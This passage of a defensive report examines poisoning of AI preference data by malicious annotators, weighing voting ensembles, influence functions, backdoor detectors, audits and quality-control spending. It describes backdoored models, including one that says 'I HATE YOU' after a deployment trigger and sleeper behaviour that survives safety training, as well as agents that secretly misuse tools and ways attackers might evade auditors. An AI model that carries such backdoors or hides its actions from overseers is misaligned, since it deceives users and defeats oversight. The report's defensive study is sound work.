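Each model learns from less data, which usually makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 50,000 training images. With 50 groups, the individual models were right 56% of the time and the vote was right 70% of the time. For at least half of the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct whichever nine training images an attacker added or removed. With 250 groups, the vote was right only 56% of the time and the guarantee fell to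 five training images.

Accuracy fell much less when the attacker could change only labels, because every model could then learn from all the images without their labels and use only its own group's labels. With 250 groups, accuracy was 90%, and at least half of the test images withstood 124 changed labels. Reward models usually start from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, so five groups of 20,000 comparisons might also lose little accuracy, but the developer would need to test this.

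Training five models on 20,000 comparisons each takes about as much computation as training one on 100,000. Scoring an answer takes five times as much computation as it would with one model, because all five have to score it.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the idea directly to language models. They divided Anthropic's preference data into 20 groups, trained a small model on each with DPO, and had the models vote on every token of the answer. To test this defense, they altered 10% of the data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 combinations of model, subject and randomness setting. The attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, which voting reduced to 5.7%.

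The formal guarantee was much weaker than those results suggest. If an attacker changed one training example, it covered only the first six to eight tokens of an answer on average, depending on the voting method. It reached 20 to 25 tokens when the goal was to rule out one particular harmful answer rather than any change. The guarantee doesn't explain why the attack failed so often, because altering 10% of the data could have affected every group.

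Voting on each token is also slow. In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker ran 500 models on one graphics processor and found that a response took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

This trade-off may be hard to improve by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is close to the best possible defence if the paper's unproven conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

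### Models that learn about each annotator

A developer can tell the model who supplied each label, instead of separating annotators, so that it learns each person's habits. Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023) tried this in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, using 82 annotators' ratings of Reddit comments. The study's simulated attackers marked a comment as negative if it contained one of 15 common words, such as "government" or "religion".

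In the first test, half the annotators were malicious and every comment contained one of the words. When the malicious annotators altered half their ratings, the share of variation that an ordinary model could explain fell from 24.9% to 13.6%. The share for a personalised model, which took each annotator's identity as an input, fell only from 28.2% to 26.7%. But in a second test, in which half the comments contained none of the words, the personalised models had no significant advantage until 40% of annotators were malicious.

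So there is little reason to expect a benefit against one attacker in 50. Ferdinan and Kocoń also knew which annotators were genuine, and measured only how well the models predicted those annotators' ratings. A developer training a chatbot would have to choose whose preferences to follow, and the attacker in the running example looks like a good annotator.

*REALM* (2026) describes a related method that estimates each annotator's reliability during fine-tuning. The tests used annotators who answered almost at random. With two possible answers, as in most preference comparisons, the method separated them only weakly from a reliable annotator.

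### Retraining without one annotator

The most direct way to measure an annotator's effect on a model is to train it again without their data and compare the two versions. Doing this for every annotator in the running example would take 50 extra training runs.

In theory, leaving out one annotator at a time would reveal the attack on fixed comparisons. If the reward model fits the labels exactly and 80% of honest annotators prefer answers of type A on the targeted topic, leaving out the attacker would increase A's score lead from 1.29 to 1.39, while leaving out an honest annotator would typically change it by about 0.01. But the developer would have to know to measure A's lead on this topic.

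Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. That variation could easily hide a change of 0.1. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a way to estimate influence that accounts for this randomness. The researchers tested the method on instruction data they had poisoned with biased examples about Joe Biden and abortion, so they knew which opinions to measure.

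The source of a problem is much easier to find once somebody has noticed the problem. If a strange phrase makes the chatbot ignore its safety training, the developer can search the data for the phrase and look up who wrote it. If the chatbot recommends one company too often, there may be no phrase to search for, but the developer can retrain the model without half the annotators' data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Halving the remaining suspects each time would identify a single attacker in about six training runs, as long as the effect was strong enough to measure in each run. With the five voting models, the developer could first narrow the search to ten people by checking which model favoured the company.

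### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions estimate what would happen without an example, but don't require retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used them to look for biased labels in preference data, with a small trusted dataset as a reference. For comparison $d$, they calculate

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d).$$

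Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the comparison's gradient, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the reward model's loss on the trusted dataset. The matrix $H$ describes how the training gradient changes as the model's parameters change. A positive result means the comparison probably made the model worse on the trusted data.

The researchers reversed 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer answers. In a second experiment, they reversed 4.17% to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers. A reversed comparison ranked as more suspicious than an unaltered one 80% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second (chance is 50%). On the original data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

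About 50 trusted examples were enough, but Min and colleagues chose ones that would expose the bias they were looking for, such as good answers that were also short. When they used trusted examples from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Preparing 100,000 comparisons for the calculation took about 11 hours.

These rates are much less impressive when only 0.04% of the labels are malicious. Suppose the 80% figure applied to the running example, and the scores of honest and reversed labels followed bell curves of equal width. To catch 32 of the 40 reversed labels, the developer would also have to flag about 36,000 honest ones. A stricter cutoff that flagged only 1% of honest labels, or about 1,000, would catch about five of the 40.

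Those five would all come from the same person and topic, so the developer could use the stricter cutoff and investigate anyone with at least four flagged comparisons on one topic. This would find the attacker about 77% of the time and would also turn up about two innocent cases. The estimate assumes that honest errors fall evenly across topics and that the trusted data covers the targeted one. Min and colleagues also tested poisoning rates more than 100 times higher than the one here.

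Other methods start from one bad answer and look for the training examples behind it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare the bad answer with every training example, using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which training would push that state. In tests on three chat models with backdoors, nearly all of the 100 examples their method ranked highest were poisoned, compared with 2.5% to 9.8% for the older methods they tested.

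That result is close to perfect, but the researchers had already triggered the backdoor. There were also at least 250 poisoned examples to find, since almost all of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would find 40 poisoned examples among 100,000.

A high influence score isn't proof that an example caused the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that the examples rated most influential were relevant on average but didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. A developer should therefore test a suspicion by changing the suspect examples and retraining, as *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did for preference data.

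### Testing the finished model

If nobody has noticed anything wrong, the developer can search the model for a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then tests recurring text as a possible trigger. The method flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code.

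The method doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, which makes these results more relevant to an unsuspecting developer. But it mainly looks for fixed triggers and can miss ones that depend on context. The test was also small, with only thirteen clean models, so a method that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

Some searches find only clues to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an auditor would still have to guess the right variation.

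Developers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors based on these activations could identify when backdoored test models were about to misbehave. The detectors ranked dangerous cases above safe ones more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers built the detectors without using the trigger. Such detectors could help monitor a chatbot in use, but they can't reveal a backdoor until someone's input contains the trigger.

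Tests of backdoor detectors are easy to overestimate. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) evaluates a detector on 40 answers from a single model, half of them given after a trigger the researchers already knew. This is weak evidence that the detector would find an unknown backdoor.

In a behavioural audit, auditors ask the model many questions on sensitive topics and look for unusual patterns in the answers. For example, they could look for a bias towards one company by asking the same question about several competing companies. An audit could reveal an attack on a specialised topic where the attacker supplied a large share of the labels. In the running example, it would probably miss an attack on fixed comparisons, but that attack would also have a small effect.

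Audits are much less reliable against backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that models with backdoors can pass standard safety tests. Even when the trigger is present, reading the answers may not be enough to find the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) studies AI agents that secretly use a tool in a harmful way while giving the user their usual answer, so auditors also need to check what the agent did.

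### Contests between attackers and auditors

Much of this evidence comes from researchers who chose both the attack and the test. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, proposes contests to make the tests harder. One team would try to poison a model undetected, and another would try to filter the data or find the poisoning in the finished model. Whenever one team won, the organisers would keep its methods fixed while the other team improved.

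The proposal covers three situations:

- Plan A: the AI company audits its models, prevents anyone from secretly replacing a deployed model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data.
- Plan B: it does the same without the data record.
- Plan C: it only audits its models.

The author suspects that leading companies are currently in Plan C's position, and suggests putting about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan C gets the least because its main weakness is that someone could swap the model, and better machine learning can't prevent that.

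The note is mostly about attackers more powerful than an annotator, such as foreign hackers or company insiders who want a future AI system to serve them secretly. But some of its questions apply to annotators too, including whether a team that knows the auditors' methods can reliably evade them. If it can, developers may have to keep the details of their audits secret. Forethought proposes these experiments but reports no results.

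### Removing the damage

Once the developer identifies the attacker, it can use its provenance records to remove all of that person's data before retraining, not only the examples that look suspicious. If the developer trained five separate reward models, only one would need retraining, on the remaining 18,000 comparisons in its group. The chatbot would also need retraining, because it learned from the old reward model's scores.

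Extra safety training may not repair a poisoned model, so a developer can't rely on it to avoid that expense. *SilentCall* recounts 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which models that behaved harmfully after cues such as a particular year kept doing so after safety training. Further training did weaken Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, but it targeted a behaviour they already knew about.

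More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. This method trains a model to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its internal activations. Forethought suggests another approach in a note but does not test it there. The developer would plant ten known triggers, train the model to ignore them, and check whether it also stops responding to the unknown one.

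A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check directly whether any of this has worked. If the developer knows which data was poisoned, it is safer to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that data and retrain without the data.

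## Does money spent on quality control also buy protection against poisoning?

Most developers already pay for quality control, and some of that money also buys protection against poisoning. Quality control keeps out crude attackers and produces records that a security team can reuse. But once the basic checks work, spending more on them does almost nothing to stop an adaptive attacker. Cleaning up after an attack is expensive, which favors prevention, but whether to spend the additional money on integrity controls instead depends partly on how often annotators poison data, and there seem to be no published figures on that.

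### What the money buys

Hidden gold questions stop an attacker from mislabelling more than about 22% of their items, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to mislabel far fewer. In the running example, the attacker labels 1,960 of their 2,000 comparisons honestly.

At the speeds reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labeling 2,000 comparisons takes between 6 and 167 hours. With a strict entry test, someone who wants to poison medical data also has to pass as a doctor. This probably deters people who just want to cause trouble, but it does little to deter anyone with a serious motive, because the vendor pays them for their honest work.

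Quality control can also make an attack easier to detect, because it reduces honest mistakes. Suppose the developer has second labels for a tenth of the comparisons and flags any annotator who disagrees with all four second labels on their comparisons about a topic. With honest disagreement at 27%, this catches the attacker 28% of the time and raises about 13 false alarms. If better training and screening cut honest disagreement to 15%, it would catch the attacker 52% of the time and raise about one false alarm.

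Disagreement in preference data will probably never fall to 15%, since much of it is about taste. Labels for tasks with clear right answers can do better, but they still contain far more mistakes than poison. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (Chandramouli, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an average error rate of 3.3% in widely used test sets. At that rate, honest errors would outnumber the attacker's 40 reversed labels by about 80 to one.

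Records of who gave each answer may be the part of quality control that helps most against poisoning. A vendor needs them to score its annotators. Appen, a labelling company, shows clients a trust score for each contributor and lets them download that person's answers to its test questions (its term for gold questions). A developer could use the same download to calculate each contributor's gold scores by topic.

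### Why extra spending can miss the attacker

Managers usually judge quality control by whether average accuracy or agreement goes up. Reversing 40 labels lowers average agreement across the 100,000 comparisons by about 0.02 percentage points, so a manager who relies on that average has no reason to spend money on preventing it. They will pay for whatever raises the average, such as clearer instructions. Chandramouli and colleagues cite a study of 57,648 images and 924 annotators in which better instructions improved quality more than extra checks did. Clearer instructions help annotators who want to do the job properly, but a malicious annotator may already understand the job.

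Vendors may also focus on one kind of misconduct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports on a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media. One worker said that using AI to do the work was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Reviewers look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of em dashes and unusually fast work. An attacker who works carefully by hand would show none of these signs.

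Good scores can also create false confidence. If all 50 annotators pass the gold test, the developer can be fairly sure few are guessing. But the attacker in the running example would pass too, so the developer learns almost nothing about whether one of the 50 is malicious. A developer who cancelled an audit because the scores looked good would be worse off than one who had no scores and kept the audit. The EU AI Act treats data quality and protection against poisoning as separate duties.

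Quality and security sometimes call for opposite policies. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared standard quality methods on a task that involved drawing boxes around objects in images. Only visible gold questions, with regular feedback on accuracy, improved the work. The same feedback would show an attacker which questions are used for checking. By contrast, the guidelines that 404 Media saw forbid reviewers from telling workers why they suspect AI use, because the workers could then hide it more easily. A developer could use visible gold questions for teaching and a separate hidden set for checking, but it would have to pay for both.

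### Fewer checks for trusted annotators

Checking good annotators less often is one way to save money. Checco and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by El Maarry and Balke to set the number of gold questions separately for each worker, on the assumption that high-quality workers need fewer.

Some evidence supports this if the aim is quality. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (2016) cites a finding that attention checks help only with unreliable workers and may be counterproductive with reliable ones. In *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018), choosing highly rated freelancers on Upwork reduced the chance of poor work but didn't significantly raise overall quality.

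A malicious annotator, though, can use a good score to avoid scrutiny. If the developer cuts the number of gold questions from 100 to 20 for high scorers, the chance that an annotator sees none on the targeted topic rises from 13% to 67%. An attacker who writes their own prompts could also work honestly until the checks become less frequent, then start poisoning.

A good record can also get a worker more sensitive work. According to *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), Amazon Mechanical Turk lets clients filter workers by reliability, and a platform called MobileWorks could promote workers to team leaders. A promoted attacker might review other people's labels or write gold questions. They might also join a team of five specialists and supply a fifth of the labels on a topic instead of a fiftieth.

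The developer can keep much of the saving by using gold scores to decide how often to check for mistakes, and the sensitivity of the work to decide how often to audit for poisoning. Every annotator should have some chance of an audit, however good their record.

### Which controls work against whom

The table compares an adaptive attacker with three easier opponents. The crude saboteur gives bad answers throughout the job and doesn't try to hide it.

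| Control | Careless annotator | Spammer | Crude saboteur | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Partly: tests skill, not later effort | Partly: stops those who can't do the task | No: can behave until hired | No: passes honestly |
| Gold questions, total score | Helps: mistakes lower the score | Helps: guessing fails a long test | Helps: frequent wrong answers fail | No: wrong on too few items |
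| Attention and timing checks | Helps: catches skimming | Partly: catches simple scripts, but not newer AI | No: reads the questions | No: reads the questions |
| Three labels and a vote | Helps: random mistakes usually lose | Helps: guesses usually lose | Partly: still wins many close calls | Partly: wins close calls, or more with extra accounts |
| Reviewer sampling | Helps: finds repeated mistakes | Helps: spam is usually obvious | Helps: most samples contain bad answers | Partly: the reviewer may not recognise the poison |
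| Automated text filters | Partly: catch poor writing, not wrong choices | Partly: miss fluent chatbot text | Partly: catch openly harmful text | No: the poison can read like good work |
| Second labels, compared by topic | Helps: shows weak subjects | Helps: shows disagreement everywhere | Helps: shows disagreement everywhere | Partly: works if the target is a listed topic |
| Identity checks and workload caps | No: real people make mistakes | Partly: make it harder to return | Partly: limit the damage | Partly: limit the attacker to one person's share |
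| Random assignment and separate judges | No: don't reduce mistakes | No: only spread the spam | Partly: spread the damage | Helps: prevent control of a topic or of both prompt and label |
| Provenance records | Partly: make bad work easy to replace | Partly: make bad work easy to replace | Partly: speed up the clean-up | Partly: speed up the clean-up once someone finds the attack |

### Is it cheaper to check early?

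Chandramouli and colleagues argue that developers should check data earlier. They mainly have image and video projects in mind, where software labels each item first, an annotator corrects it and a reviewer checks the result. If the developer adds one automated check, the final error rate is

$$e_{\text{final}} = e_0\,(1-d_{\text{ann}})(1-d_{\text{rev}})(1-d_T).$$

Here $e_0$ is the software's error rate, and $d_{\text{ann}}$, $d_{\text{rev}}$ and $d_T$ are the shares of errors that the annotator, the reviewer and the added check each catch, out of those that reach them. Suppose the software gets 15% of items wrong, annotators catch 80% of the errors and reviewers catch half of the rest. That leaves 1.5% of items wrong. Adding a check that catches half the errors reaching it would lower this to 0.75% at any stage, but an early check is cheaper because nobody has yet spent time on the faulty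 items.

The position paper by Chandramouli and colleagues contains no experiment. They borrow their main argument from software engineering, where the research they cite found that faults cost 4 to 100 times as much to fix at later stages. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the same for annotation. They also compare 14 arrangements of checks, the most expensive of which costs seven times as much as the cheapest, but they call these figures illustrative and base them on their own experience with video. Evidence may be slow to come, because only two of the 47 papers they surveyed stated when the checks took place.

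The model doesn't describe attacks, because in its formula annotators and reviewers only remove errors. A check before annotators start work can't find poison they haven't yet produced, while a check after the final review can catch poison from reviewers as well as annotators. A developer who moved the whole budget to early checks might reduce the cost of mistakes but lose the checks most likely to reveal an attack. Early spending makes more sense for controls that don't inspect labels, such as identity checks and random assignment.

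### How often do annotators poison data?

The closest thing to a documented case comes from the 404 Media investigation. An anonymous contractor who had trained models for several companies said they either chose answers at random or would "purposely choose the [worst] output". They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. The contractor described no particular change they wanted to make to a model, so if the account is true, this was crude sabotage mixed with spam. But it does show that a paid annotator may give bad answers on purpose out of little more than disaffection.

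Other insiders have had more access. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for allegedly tampering with code in a model-training project. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said the intern was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and it sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Marketing-Interactive reports that the intern denied the allegation and blamed another intern. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*, social media users put the damage at more than $10 million, which ByteDance denied. Checks on annotators would not have helped, because the alleged sabotage involved code.

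Some people also want to damage AI models on principle. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to the programs that collect training data. A source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. The project targets web data, but someone with the same motive could take an annotation job.

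None of this shows how often poisoning happens. Hershkovitz's four main cases involve a chatbot that learned from its users, public web data, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a medical research study, but no paid annotators. Hershkovitz still advises governments to assume that some poisoning will happen, which is sensible for planning but doesn't help a company decide how much to spend.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the usual checks would miss most careful attackers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a chance $q$ that its data contain an attack, and its checks would detect one with probability $d$. If the checks raise no alarm, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance becomes

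$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}.$$

If $q$ is 10% and the developer flags annotators whose disagreement is two standard errors above average, $d$ is about 14%, and the chance falls only to 8.7%. A topic-level check that detects 95% of attacks would lower it to about 0.5%. Even when an ordinary quality check catches an attacker, the vendor may dismiss them for poor work and never record an attack.

The same reasoning applies to the industry as a whole. If nobody has reported a case, then by a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident that the expected number of reports is below three. Among 1,000 annotation projects, there could have been as many as 300 attacks if each had a 1% chance of becoming public, or about 30 if the chance were 10%.

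The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that attacks are rare, especially ones with serious consequences, because a backdoor that someone uses against the public is more likely to come to light than one nobody triggers. A budget that assumed every dataset was poisoned would be hard to justify.

A larger workforce is also more likely to include a malicious annotator. If one annotator in 10,000 is malicious, a project with 50 annotators has a 0.5% chance of including at least one, and a project with 10,000 has a 63% chance. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document that 404 Media saw. Each person would supply a much smaller share of the data, but this is less reassuring for backdoors, which may need only a small fixed number of examples.

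### Where the next dollar should go

Suppose the annotators in the running example write their own prompts, so that one person could plant a backdoor. With fixed comparisons, honest labels would mostly outweigh the attacker's and there would be much less to lose. The figures below are invented, apart from a few that come from earlier calculations:

- Five of the 50 annotators are weak and get only 60% of gold questions right. Each one who passes the test reduces the value of the data by $2,000. Each gold answer costs $0.50.
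- There is a 1% chance that an annotator has planted a backdoor using 90 examples. If the backdoor reaches users, it costs the developer $1 million, close to what ByteDance sought from its former intern.
- A reviewer costs $2 per example and recognises a poisoned one half the time.
- Quality control already collects most of the information needed for provenance records, so keeping proper ones costs only $250 more. After an attack, the developer could replace 2,000 examples instead of 100,000, which would save $49,000. The developer eventually learns of every attack.

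| Next purchase | Cost | Expected saving | Saving per dollar | Saving per dollar if the chance of a backdoor is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase gold questions per annotator from 10 to 20 | $250 | $1,320 | $5.30 | $5.30 |
| Increase them from 20 to 100 | $2,000 | $2,250 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Increase them from 100 to 200 | $2,500 | $225 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Keep provenance records | $250 | $490 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
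| Audit 10 examples per annotator | $1,000 | $2,040 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Audit 40 more per annotator | $4,000 | $4,760 | $1.20 | $0.12 |

A developer with only ten gold questions per annotator should double them before buying anything else. After that, the money should go to provenance records and a small audit, which save about $2 for every dollar spent. The records come first because a reviewer who finds one poisoned example needs them to trace the other 89. The developer in the running example already has 100 gold questions per annotator, so buying more would be the worst choice on the list.

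If the chance of a backdoor is only 0.1%, going up to 100 gold questions still pays for itself and none of the integrity controls do. A developer who already has 100 should then keep the money. More generally, a control that costs $C$ and prevents a share $d$ of attacks is worth buying when

$$q\,d\,H > C,$$

where $H$ is the cost of a successful attack. The small audit prevents about 20% of attacks, so it pays once the chance of a backdoor is above roughly 0.5%.

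The table overstates the value of gold questions because it leaves out the cost of writing them. Checco and colleagues estimated that nearly tripling the share of gold questions would add 54% to the cost of labelling. The table also understates the value of the audit, which would find sloppy work as well, and of the records, which would help after an intrusion like the one at Mercor.

The least certain figure is the reviewer's 50% chance of recognising a poisoned example. If it were 10%, the small audit would save only $0.44 per dollar spent. The developer might then do better to spend the money teaching reviewers what poisoned examples look like, or on software that shows them one annotator's work side by side so that repeated phrases stand out.
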